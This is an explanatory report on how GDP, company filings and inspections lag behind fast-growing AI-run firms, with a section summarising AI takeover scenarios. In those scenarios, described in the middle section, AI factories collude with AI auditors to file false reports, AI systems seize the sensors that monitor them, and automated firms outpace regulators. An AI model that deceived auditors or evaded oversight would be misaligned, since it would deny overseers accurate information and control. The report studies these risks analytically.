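# How Far Official Statistics and Regulatory Reports Lag Behind Fast-Growing Automated Firms

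## What official agencies learn about a firm, and how late

Governments track the businesses in their territory through official statistics and regulatory reports. Official statistics add up what large numbers of firms sell, spend and pay. The best known come from the national accounts, which record a country's output, income and spending, and whose main figure is gross domestic product (GDP). Regulatory reports cover one firm at a time. They include a listed company's quarterly accounts, a bank's returns to its supervisor and an inspector's report on a plant visit. Most of these records are produced monthly, quarterly or annually, and weeks or months pass before anyone outside the firm can read them.

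Companies that grow by hiring staff and signing leases rarely change much faster than official statistics and reports can record. An automated firm, meaning a company in which AI systems make and carry out most operating decisions with few or no employees, might. If such a firm doubled its sales every month, or split itself into twenty companies over a weekend, officials who relied on the ordinary record would have outdated information, possibly about the wrong entity. How outdated depends partly on the reference period, which is the stretch of time that a statistic or report describes, and the reporting lag, which is the time between an event in a firm and the first official figure or report that reflects it.

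### The reporting calendar

The United States divides its official statistics among several agencies. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), part of the Commerce Department, compiles GDP, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts jobs, and the Census Bureau surveys businesses. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the bank supervisors and the tax authority each collect their own reports.

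BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021) describes how the agency releases GDP estimates in stages. About a month after a quarter ends, it publishes an "advance" estimate, based mostly on monthly surveys that cover two or three months of the quarter. Where no data have arrived, its staff extend earlier trends and use judgment. Second and third estimates follow at monthly intervals. A yearly update revises estimates for roughly the previous five years. About every five years, a comprehensive update incorporates the economic census, which is the Census Bureau's full count of business activity, and any changes of definition.

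Early revisions to GDP growth can be sizeable. On 29 October 2026 BEA put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.4%. Four weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the revision to business investment in the AI buildout and software, and to consumer spending. BEA had also raised its second-quarter estimate, from 1.5% in the first release on 30 July to 2.2% by the autumn. Because these rates are annualised, the 0.9-point revision to the third quarter is only about 0.2% of that quarter's output, so the first estimate was close for the economy as a whole.

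Job counts arrive sooner. BLS asks about 119,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. It typically publishes the national total on the third Friday after that period ends, according to its *CES Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Channel | Reference period | First available | Later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
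| GDP | A quarter | About 30 days after the quarter | Two more estimates at monthly intervals, a yearly update, a comprehensive update about every five years |
| Monthly payrolls | The pay period that includes the 12th | About three weeks | In each of the next two months, then once a year against tax records |
| Economic census | One year in five | More than a year after the census year, with detail later still | Feeds the comprehensive GDP update |
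| Listed companies' filings | Each of the first three quarters, then the full year | 40 or 45 days for a quarter, 60 to 90 for a year | Restatements, if someone finds an error |
| Bank returns | A quarter | About 30 days | Amended returns |
| Corporate tax returns | A tax year | Three and a half months, or nine and a half with an extension | Amended returns and audits, often years later |
| Inspections | The visit, and the records the inspector asks for | Weeks or months, often with no publication | The next visit |

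Larger companies have 40 days to file their quarterly reports and the rest have 45, according to the law firm Jeffer Mangels. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* describes a plan to let companies report every half-year instead. The reporting duty applies to companies with publicly registered securities, so a private American company can take in billions of dollars and publish no accounts. Automation would not in itself push a firm to list its shares.

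Inspections are the least regular way agencies learn about a firm. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Supervisors keep the findings confidential. Many other businesses see an inspector only after a complaint or an accident.

Tax returns have the longest lag. The firm files within the year, but the statistical tabulations take far longer. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) listed 2023 tax returns among the new data for the update of 30 September 2026, which was 33 months after the end of 2023. It said that even preliminary 2024 returns would not be ready. The Census Bureau published part of its annual business survey for 2023 in the summer of 2025, but without the detail that BEA needed for its 2025 update.

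More detailed official statistics generally come out later. BEA published 2024 GDP by county in February 2026. Its growth accounts by industry, released that April under a title about the expansion of AI, also ended at 2024 (BEA 2026). BEA's *Release Schedule* listed the 2024 figures on the American affiliates of foreign multinationals for July 2026. An official who wanted to break down economic activity by industry, county and foreign ownership would have been working with data a year and a half old.

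In the United Kingdom, every limited company, including private ones, must file accounts with a public registry, so the public record covers firms that the American one leaves out. However, a private company has nine months after its year-end to file, and a small one may file very little. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes both monthly and quarterly GDP estimates, but its early figures have been revised upward on average. Since 2007, the first quarterly estimates have implied average growth of 0.76% a year, little more than half the 1.34% in the revised figures, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Better Statistics, Better Government* (2026). Part of that difference may come from new methods rather than late data, since statisticians usually introduce both together.

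### Why the delays exist

Some of the lag is unavoidable. A quarterly figure cannot exist before the quarter is over, and BLS cannot ask about a pay period until the employer has run the payroll. BLS had between 9 and 15 days to gather replies for a first estimate, according to its older guidance (*Technical information*). *Revisions in Payroll Data* (Hatch Maxfield 2025) notes that employers who pay monthly may have nothing to report by then. A newly reporting employer takes even longer to count toward the estimate, because BLS measures month-to-month change only from employers that have reported two months in a row (Congressional Research Service, *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*).

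BEA must then check and convert the data behind GDP. Most of the data come from other bodies, which, as BEA (2019) acknowledges, usually collected them for some other purpose, so BEA staff have to adjust each series for timing and definition and fill any remaining gaps. Political trouble can also delay the estimates. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 pushed the first estimate of that year's third-quarter growth from 30 October into December, and BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025) replaced two scheduled releases.

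Confidentiality rules delay official statistics somewhat and remove much of their detail. Firms answer statistical surveys on the promise that nobody will use the answers against them, and federal law bars statistical agencies from giving a respondent's data to a regulator for enforcement. A statistician who notices a firm's extraordinary growth in the raw returns might therefore have no lawful way to tell the firm's regulator. BLS's *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark* explains that the agency also checks, before publishing a series, that readers could not identify the respondents. This requirement limits publication most where one firm dominates a small industry, which is where outsiders would most want the data.

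Surveys take up firms' time, which also limits what agencies can learn. Agencies therefore survey a sample of firms, concentrating on those that account for most of what they want to measure. Employers with fewer than ten staff make up 73% of private employer accounts in the BLS records but only 34% of the payroll sample, while the largest employers are heavily overrepresented. This is the right design for counting jobs, but it means that an automated firm with four employees and a billion dollars of revenue would fall in the most thinly sampled group.

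More funding would help agencies publish somewhat sooner. An IMF manual on national accounts attributes the conflict between timeliness and accuracy to users who want different things from the same limited staff. Card payments and other private data could also help, as they did during the pandemic, but Riley (2025), in *It's Time to Modernize Measures of Growth*, warns of noise, double counting and inadequate samples. Agencies usually do what BEA does, which is to publish early estimates from incomplete data and correct them later.

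### What the figures were built for

The national accounts came out of the Great Depression. Their history, which BEA recounts in its handbook, is partly one of governments discovering during emergencies that their figures were too slow. Before the 1930s American officials had only scattered and sometimes contradictory data on the economy, and the Commerce Department commissioned the economist Simon Kuznets to estimate national income. He and his colleagues reported to the Senate in 1934. Monthly income figures followed in 1938 and were useful immediately. Officials could see from them that incomes had fallen 11% between August 1937 and March 1938, a drop that annual statistics could not track. Officials planning war production then needed a measure of spending and output, and the one they developed was the forerunner of GDP.

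The main users today are the White House, Congress, the Federal Reserve, forecasters and investors, who want to know whether the economy is growing, whether growth is speeding up, and how it compares with the trend. BEA judges its first estimates by how well they answer these questions and considers them reliable, citing periodic studies of its own revisions. In the autumn of 2026, for example, third-quarter growth was well above the second quarter's 2.2% whether it was put at 3.4% or 4.3%, and a central banker would have drawn much the same conclusion from either number.

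None of these sources was designed to monitor single firms. GDP is a sum, so one company's activity can be invisible in it or distort it even when the figures are compiled correctly. The reports and inspections that cover individual firms each have a narrow purpose. Company filings exist to protect investors, bank returns to protect depositors and the financial system, tax returns to raise revenue, and inspections to enforce particular rules. No American agency is responsible for following a whole company from week to week, and until recently there was little clear reason for one to do so.

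### Four ways to miss a firm

Delay is only one possible reason officials miss something important about a firm. A delay gap is a miss that occurs because officials receive information, or act on it, too late. The AI-related investment of summer 2026 is a mild example, because part of it entered the growth figures only with the November revision.

A coverage gap occurs when a firm or activity is outside what the agency collects. Riley points out that national accountants leave search engines, social media and open-source software out of household consumption because households pay nothing for them, although experiments show that people value them. National accountants are also only starting to include business investment in data, under the first revision of the international standard since 2008. Riley cites research by Carol Corrado and colleagues at the Conference Board, who estimate that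 half of all intangible investment in advanced economies is essentially investment in data. Data and software might be nearly all that an automated firm owned.

A classification gap occurs when an activity is recorded under a rule or category that does not fit it. Services make up more than 80% of British output, yet fewer than half of the detailed industry codes are specific to services, and no official data identify the country's AI sector. The Tony Blair Institute therefore has to use an estimate from a private data company, The Data City, which puts the sector at more than 400,000 workers and £270 billion in turnover. Official surveys may well have reached many of those businesses but counted them under other industries.

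Last, a legibility gap is a miss that occurs when people have the information but cannot tell what it means or whether it is true. BEA had a small one with the consumer price index for legal services. BLS last published that index for September 2024 and afterwards gave BEA unpublished monthly values, in which BEA staff saw erratic movements they could not corroborate. BEA planned to switch to a substitute with the 2026 annual update.

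Coverage gaps and delay gaps need different remedies. Faster publication closes a delay gap but does nothing for a firm that no survey reaches. The two are not always distinct. A new company is at first missing from the business register, the list of known firms from which a statistical agency draws its survey samples. BLS calls the lag before a new firm appears on its own list "unavoidable", and until then it estimates the jobs in new firms with a statistical model. Once the firm is on the list, the coverage gap becomes a delay gap.

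### How far behind a figure falls

The example below uses round numbers to illustrate the effect of delay alone. It is not a forecast of how any firm will grow.

Take a firm that grows at a steady exponential rate with a doubling time of T days, the time it takes to double in size. An agency reports its average size over a reference period of P days and publishes the figure D days after the period ends. Set the firm's size on the last day of the period at 1. D days later it is 2^(D/T). The average over the period is lower than 1, because the firm was smaller at the start, and integrating the growth curve gives (1 − e^(−x))/x, where x = P ln 2 / T. Dividing the present size by the reported one:

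present size ÷ reported average size = 2^(D/T) × x / (1 − e^(−x))

A quarterly figure covers a period of 90 days (P). If it appears a month after the quarter ends, the time since the end of that quarter (D) is 30 days at publication and rises to 120 days just before the next quarter's figure comes out.

| The firm doubles every | Multiple of reported size on publication day | Just before the next release |
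|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.15 | 1.37 |
| 90 days | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 30 days | 4.8 | 38 |

The quarterly figure still gives a usable idea of the size of a firm that doubles every year, which is very fast growth by ordinary standards. If a firm doubles every 30 days, the figure is useless for most purposes by the day it appears.

The factor of 38 is the product of three smaller ones: 2.4 from averaging over a quarter, 2 from the month before publication, and 8 from the 90-day wait for the next release. When a firm grows very fast, publishing figures more often reduces the error more than publishing them sooner. If the agency published its quarterly figure the moment the quarter ended, the firm would still reach 19 times its reported size before the next one. A monthly figure with the same 30-day delay would never be off by more than a factor of about 5.5.

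Slow reporting channels give badly outdated figures even for firms that grow much more slowly. A firm that doubled in size every year from 2023 onwards would have been about nine times its average 2023 size by September 2026, when the 2023 tax tabulations were due to be included in GDP.

The formula assumes that the agency covers the firm, measures it correctly and publishes a separate figure for it, which GDP never provides. It also assumes steady growth. No firm could double monthly for long, since a year of it would make the firm about four thousand times larger, so the bottom row of the table can only describe a short burst. The errors the formula gives are relatively easy to correct, because anyone who knew the doubling time could use it to update the old figure.

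A multiplier can't correct old figures for a change in a firm's structure. Suppose that between the end of the quarter and the day of publication, the firm splits into a dozen legal entities, transfers its software to a foreign subsidiary, and switches from selling advice to trading freight. Each new entity then needs a place on the register and an industry code, and some may not have to file anything publicly. Statisticians normally fill gaps by extending the earlier trend, which in this case would carry forward a business that no longer existed. BLS introduces updated industry codes into its main census of employers each first quarter, so a firm that changed its line of work in April could keep its old code for the rest of the year.

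## The scenario in which automated companies outrun their overseers

Official agencies have rarely had to follow firms that change faster than the reporting calendar, so the fullest descriptions of such firms come from people who write about the risks of AI. Several of these descriptions are stories about the future. The writers worry that people could lose control of the economy, and in the worst versions die out, without any single company or AI system setting out to cause it. In each story, the trouble grows partly because governments can no longer follow what companies are doing.

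### The production web

The best-known version comes from AI safety researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He imagines technology companies selling "management assistant" software that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. It then replaces managers at one level after another, including some chief executives.

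Competition spreads the software, because companies that still wait for people to decide lose ground to automated ones, which negotiate faster and handle more deals at once. Mostly automated companies begin trading with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web. It can run without input from any company outside it, and within a few years software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of its companies.

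Human-run banks become too slow to handle the companies' money, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators struggle to work out how the companies make so much so cheaply, and they learn little from audits because the companies' deals no longer leave a record of ordinary payments. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

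Critch then retells the story with some steps changed. In one variant the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another the banks automate too, so they keep up with the payments, and governments demand more regular and detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Closer reporting is the obvious remedy, but it fails in the story because some countries set looser rules to attract the companies. Their economies boom, and stricter countries either relax their own rules or lose influence.

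Critch argues that competitive pressure leads to the same result whichever company, bank or government takes each step, and calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. The outcome does not depend on how or when regulators fall behind, as long as they eventually do. But the stories assume that they will. Critch does not estimate how fast the companies grow or how much reporting governments could enforce if they acted together.

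### Auditing the auditors

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published a similar story soon after Critch's, but with far more competent overseers. In his story, machine-learning systems run factories, warehouses and shipping, and automated investors fund new plants based on forecasts and audits written by other AI systems. People can no longer judge a factory design or an investment case, so they rely on results, such as whether the products sell and the money arrives.

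The early failures are familiar. An AI adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and produces an excellent fourth-quarter report despite earning no revenue.

Society responds with sensible measures, which work for a long time. Developers train the systems on the corrected figures and heavily penalize audits that prove wrong. They also audit the auditors, and install so many cameras and other sensors that corrupting one would hide little. But the automated factories come to make mostly components for other automated factories. Inspectors can take a factory apart and trace a piece of machinery along the supply chain without learning what it is for, and they have to ask another AI system whether a plant is making consumer goods or weapons. Some AI auditors always report that there is no problem, while others, trained to be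 more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people understand. Eventually the machines take over the sensors, and no report shows that anything has happened.

Christiano did not offer this scenario as his forecast, because it assumes that making AI systems do what people want is harder than he expected and that society handles AI better than he expected. It also assumes that the world takes about three years to go from somewhat strange to unrecognisable, which he thought was a little fast. He considered a much slower transition significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

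### An economy that looks healthy

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI system deceives anyone. They argue that economies serve people fairly well because they depend on people's work and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour about 60%. If AI systems did the work, people would lose their wages and much of their influence over what companies produce.

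The paper predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will lose out to companies that don't. It also predicts that regulation will lag, because many rules, such as those on minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, apply to human employees. AI systems face few equivalent rules.

In the milder of the paper's two outcomes, people stay rich while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. GDP rises quickly, and the apparent prosperity may hide this change. In the harsher outcome, financial markets move too fast for people to take part, and the economy becomes too complex for them to regulate effectively.

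Official statistics would pick up some of this, though not in the headline growth rate. The national accounts already record labour's share of income and households' share of spending, so statisticians could see a long fall in either without understanding any of the automated firms.

### Late information and information nobody can understand

Kulveit and colleagues describe AI labour as likely to be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". Speed creates a delay gap, while complexity creates a legibility gap that would remain even if every report arrived on time. Size alone is more a matter of having enough inspectors and choosing good samples.

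A firm can have either problem without the other. If an automated firm sold one model of phone case and doubled in size every month, its official figures would fall far behind, but anyone who saw its current accounts could understand them. A slow-growing insurer might write contracts so complex that no outsider could value them. Christiano's story is almost entirely about legibility, since the sensors report continuously and faster publication would add nothing. The production web has both problems. It also has a coverage gap, because the move to new currencies takes payments out of the records that auditors use.

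The larger worry doesn't depend on extreme speed either. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) assumes that change will stay slow enough for people to engage with it, which rules out radical upheavals within days or weeks. Bales still finds it plausible that harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and lost wages could add up to a catastrophe.

Not every legibility gap does harm. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), Christiano points out that he could not explain what goes on inside an Amazon warehouse, and that most people already live among things they don't understand. Today, though, somebody usually does understand them. In the world he describes, there might be no such person, and AI systems would have to detect most of the bad behaviour by other AI systems. He doesn't regard that as bad in itself, but everyone would then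 be relying on the AI systems that do the monitoring.

Speed and complexity interact because understanding takes time. Suppose auditors need six months to work through a company's contracts. They can manage if the contracts stay roughly the same, but if the company rewrites them every week, the auditors will never finish. More frequent reports would not help them and might give them more to read. Requiring a firm to keep its legal structure fixed for a quarter might help more, though it would burden the firm.

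### Why an honest chief executive might not explain

In the discussion under Critch's post, Christiano objected to the production web scenario. He argued that an AI chief executive that wants what its owners want should discuss the situation openly with the board and welcome human help in avoiding a disaster, even if other firms had gone astray. He also doubted that competition would force firms to abandon their owners' interests, because a firm can invest as aggressively as its rivals and still let its owners decide what to do with the proceeds. He thought preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little.

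Critch answered that the board has already given up such meetings to move faster. At first the AI chief executive checks in regularly, but the board comes to see these meetings as slow and bureaucratic. It tells the AI to act without them, perhaps after the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Each board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, perhaps partly because of antitrust law. Critch agreed that looking after people would take few resources in the long run. He saw the danger in the early period, when firms that ignored human values could quickly outcompete the rest.

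This reply is more convincing about asking permission beforehand than about explaining decisions afterwards. A firm loses time if it seeks approval before every deal, but it loses almost none if an AI system writes up each deal after closing it, or has a second copy of itself do the writing. Nearly all the reports that firms file with governments are written afterwards, so competition alone gives a firm little reason to stop producing them, though it may well give the firm a reason to make them flattering. Finding out whether the reports are true is harder, and researchers have begun to test how well AI systems keep books and to estimate what it costs people to check their work.

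A reader of Christiano's story asked why an AI inspector would not earn a large reward by exposing the other AI systems. Christiano agreed that it would, if it could show people the evidence in a form they understood. His ending therefore requires plans that do not look clearly bad to people even after somebody has pointed out every catch. He named this as one of the main ways the story was gloomier than his real expectations. Whether a government could use AI inspectors depends largely on whether honest explanations of complicated firms can be made short enough for a person to check, and none of these authors has evidence on that.

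### How quickly firms are taking up AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the economy will change fast enough for any of this to happen soon. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations learning to use them. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too. They also expect firms to keep people in control, partly because a poorly controlled AI system makes too many mistakes to be worth running.

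Surveys of existing firms mostly support them. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Census data charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Averaging six surveys, Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share was about 41% among firms with at least 250 employees.

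Other sources give much higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September. That figure comes from the spending records of businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card company, and leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, reports that 69% of firms use AI.

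The sources agree more on how little has changed inside these firms. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected effects over the next three, including a 0.7% cut in jobs. According to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for the Federal Reserve banks of Atlanta and Richmond, and in *AI, Productivity, and Work* they call adoption "widespread but shallow".

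Even the fortnightly Census survey's question about AI has changed. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in producing goods or services. The bureau then widened the question to any business function, and Tabarrok notes that measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18%. On 19 October 2026, to comply with an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the questionnaire. Willison hopes that businesses won't be confused, since the new wording mentions the old term. Under any of these wordings, a firm that drafts adverts with a chatbot and a firm that AI runs entirely could both answer "yes", so the survey can't count automated firms.

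*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, while the firms that produce AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. Effects on jobs and productivity still look small. Most of the analysis was finished in June, so it was about five months old when the Fed published the paper on 12 November 2026.

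AI developers employ thousands of people and are not automated firms, but their growth shows a limit to the slow-diffusion argument, which is strongest for old firms that have to change their habits. A company built around AI from the start has no old routines to redesign. It still needs customers, suppliers and permits, so it has to wait for people at several points. In the production web, firms avoid these waits by trading mostly with one another, which requires many capable automated firms to exist already.

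### Businesses that AI runs today

The automated firms that researchers have publicly tested so far are tiny and lose money. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has run several of the tests. In April 2026 it gave an agent built on Google's Gemini $21,000 and a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained permits for outdoor seating. People did the catering. By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. The agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days it ordered bread too late for sandwiches. Andon attributes these mistakes to the limited amount of text the model can process at one time, which makes it lose track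 of old orders.

An AI manager called Luna had the same weakness at Andon's shop in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how a local reporter visited the following month and found no customers. Lapses like the forgotten policy also bear on Christiano's objection, because an AI chief executive can explain its past decisions to a board or an inspector only if it has kept usable records of them.

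Finding customers has been the main obstacle for online businesses. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that had 24 hours, a working iPhone app and $350 in cash. The agent made some legitimate improvements to the app's code and spent most of the day looking for a way to reach buyers. It finished with $250.50, five more users and no new revenue.

The largest and most recent of these experiments is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026. Three leading models each devised and started five businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. It could also create more AI agents to help. The rules banned human help and unsolicited sales messages. Customers had to receive their orders within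 24 hours, and the product had to be something they could not get by asking a chatbot.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Combined loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

All fifteen lost money. The model with the smallest losses sold nothing and came first largely because it spent little, including just $65 per business on advertising. Claude's businesses, which included a Christmas service called Santa Picked Up and a printer of funeral programmes, made nearly all the sales.

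These results are evidence against the idea that automated firms are about to outgrow anyone, but they are weaker evidence about the next few years. Most new businesses lose money in their first week, 77 hours is hardly enough time to build a customer base, and the ban on unsolicited messages ruled out one common way of finding buyers. The models also quickly chose a product, built a website and started trading, which usually takes a founder weeks.

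The experiment shows on a small scale how much official sources could miss. All fifteen businesses opened on 30 November and the test ended that same week, within the two weeks between releases of the Census Bureau's AI survey. The survey would have missed them even in a longer test, because it covers only businesses with employees.

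## Nvidia and Ireland: single companies that GDP misread

A survey could miss a business that is a few days old. More surprisingly, GDP could miss much of the output of Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI systems. Nvidia has tens of thousands of employees and is not an automated firm, but its case is relevant because it grew extremely fast and mainly contributes designs, which other companies turn into goods abroad.

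The gap came to light because measured GDP growth has stayed modest even though American companies invest about $400 billion a year in computing equipment, nearly three times as much as in 2023. The usual explanation is that most of the equipment comes from abroad, and BEA subtracts imports when it calculates GDP. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data-centre buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. It assumes that imports made up 75% of the extra investment, and close to 90% of the computers. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes a starker pattern in late 2025, when companies spent heavily on AI hardware and imports cancelled most of the effect on GDP.

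*The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (August 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, argues that this explanation is incomplete because much of the price of the imported servers goes to American companies.

### One chip's route through the accounts

BEA calculates GDP by adding spending in the United States to exports and subtracting imports. The subtraction is meant to remove value that foreigners created. When an import contains American work, the total is correct only if that work was recorded as an export when it left the country.

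Epoch gives the example of a single chip, using made-up round prices. Nvidia sends the design to foreign contractors such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and pays them $10,000 to make and package the chip. While the chip is still abroad, Nvidia sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker builds it into a server, which it sells to an American data centre for $50,000. The contractors have added $10,000 of value, the server maker another $10,000, and Nvidia $30,000.

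| Entry in US GDP | With every step recorded | In the actual accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports (Nvidia's contribution) | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports (the finished server) | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Value added in the United States | $30,000 | $0 |

The export is missing because American figures on goods exports come from customs records, and the chip was never shipped from the United States. When the chip arrives there inside a server, customs records the server's full price, including Nvidia's $30,000, and BEA subtracts all of it from GDP.

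GDP counts what Nvidia spends on designing a chip as investment in research and development, but it leaves out the income the design later earns. Epoch compares this to counting the construction of a furniture factory but none of the furniture.

Epoch then checked whether BEA might be recording the $30,000 under another heading. It is unlikely to be in exports of intellectual property, because Nvidia pays TSMC, which pays nothing for Nvidia's designs. Those exports did rise by $45 billion between 2023 and 2025, but about 65% of the increase came from tax havens such as Ireland and Switzerland, while most of Nvidia's contractors are in Taiwan. Exports of computer services show no jump that matches Nvidia's growth. Merchanting, BEA's category for goods that an American firm buys and resells abroad, covers only goods resold in the same condition. Nvidia doesn't qualify because it buys bare pieces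 of silicon and sells packaged chips, and the whole category comes to less than $1 billion a year.

The value is missing from Taiwan's GDP too, because Taiwanese statisticians adjust their trade figures for who owns the goods. They count what Nvidia pays TSMC but not what Nvidia earns by selling the chip on. Nvidia's margin on such a chip would be missing even from the combined GDP of every country in the world.

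Epoch asked BEA to confirm the analysis. BEA replied that customs documents contain no information about goods that a contractor's customer sells from one foreign country to another, and that it had no other source for them. The reply supports Epoch's account of the mechanism, but in the part Epoch quotes, BEA does not endorse any estimate of the size of the effect.

### How much is missing

Epoch can't observe the missing sales either, so it uses the operating income Nvidia books in the United States as a stand-in. This estimate could be too high, because Nvidia may import some chips at cost, with no margin for BEA to subtract. It could also be too low, because operating income excludes what Nvidia spends in the United States to coordinate production.

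On this basis, official estimates of annualised growth in recent quarters have been about 0.3 percentage points too low. That is substantial for one company, but smaller than some ordinary revisions, such as the 0.7 points that BEA added to its first estimate of second-quarter growth. BEA made that correction within months using later data, but its revisions do not correct the Nvidia error.

The error in the growth rate depends on how fast Nvidia's profits are rising, not on how large they are. In an economy of about $30 trillion, an extra $90 billion of unrecorded profit in one year lowers measured growth by 0.3 percentage points. If the profits then stopped rising, measured GDP would still be too low, but its growth rate would be right again. If they fell, BEA would miss the fall, and measured growth would be too high.

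Epoch calculates that the error in the growth rate will reach 1.78 percentage points by the last quarter of 2028 if Nvidia's income keeps growing exponentially at its recent pace. That assumption is demanding, because Nvidia's American profits would have to be rising by more than $500 billion a year, over four times the roughly $120 billion it earned there before tax in the year to January 2026.

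BEA's second measure, gross domestic income (GDI), includes the value that GDP misses. It adds up the wages, profits and taxes that production generates, including Nvidia's American profits and payroll, and in principle it equals GDP. But GDI has errors too, partly because some people understate their income to the tax authority, and the data for accurate estimates take longer to arrive. In the first quarter of 2026, GDI was 0.9% lower than GDP, even though it included Nvidia. In BEA's latest figures, GDI grew by 4.4% in the third quarter and GDP by 4.3%. If Nvidia were the only difference between the two measures, GDI should have grown about 0.3 percentage points faster, but the other errors are large enough to hide an effect of that size.

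Epoch's correction would change estimates of output more than estimates of jobs, because adding Nvidia's profits to GDP would not increase the number of people employed. Furman also concludes that the buildout has lowered unemployment by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### Why Apple's phones count and Nvidia's chips don't

Apple also designs products in California and pays foreign companies to make them. When it sells an iPhone in the United States, the phone enters the country at the price Apple paid the manufacturer, and Apple adds its markup afterwards, so the markup counts towards GDP. When it sells one abroad, the seller is usually a foreign Apple subsidiary, which passes the markup to the parent company as a payment for intellectual property. BEA records that payment as an export.

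According to Epoch, the gap occurs only when an American firm has a product made abroad, transforms it before selling it abroad, and receives no separate payment for its intellectual property. Other American chip designers do this too, but including the five largest barely changes the estimate. Epoch also had an AI agent look for similar gaps in all 414 of BEA's detailed industries. The agent attributed about $140 billion to semiconductors and about $4 billion to all other industries combined. Epoch spot-checked these estimates but warns against relying on the $4 billion figure.

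Nvidia could probably close the gap by rewriting its contracts. If TSMC paid for the right to use Nvidia's designs and sold the chips on its own account, the United States would record an export, even though the chips would travel the same route. A firm that could redraft all its contracts in an afternoon could therefore move billions of dollars into or out of GDP without changing what it makes.

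### A rule the United States did not adopt

An international rule that would have counted Nvidia's margin has existed for well over a decade. Under the sixth edition of the International Monetary Fund's manual on recording foreign trade, countries should track the ownership of goods rather than their physical movement. The United States would then record an import of Epoch's chip from Taiwan for $10,000 and an export to the server maker for $40,000, as though the chip had passed through Nvidia's premises.

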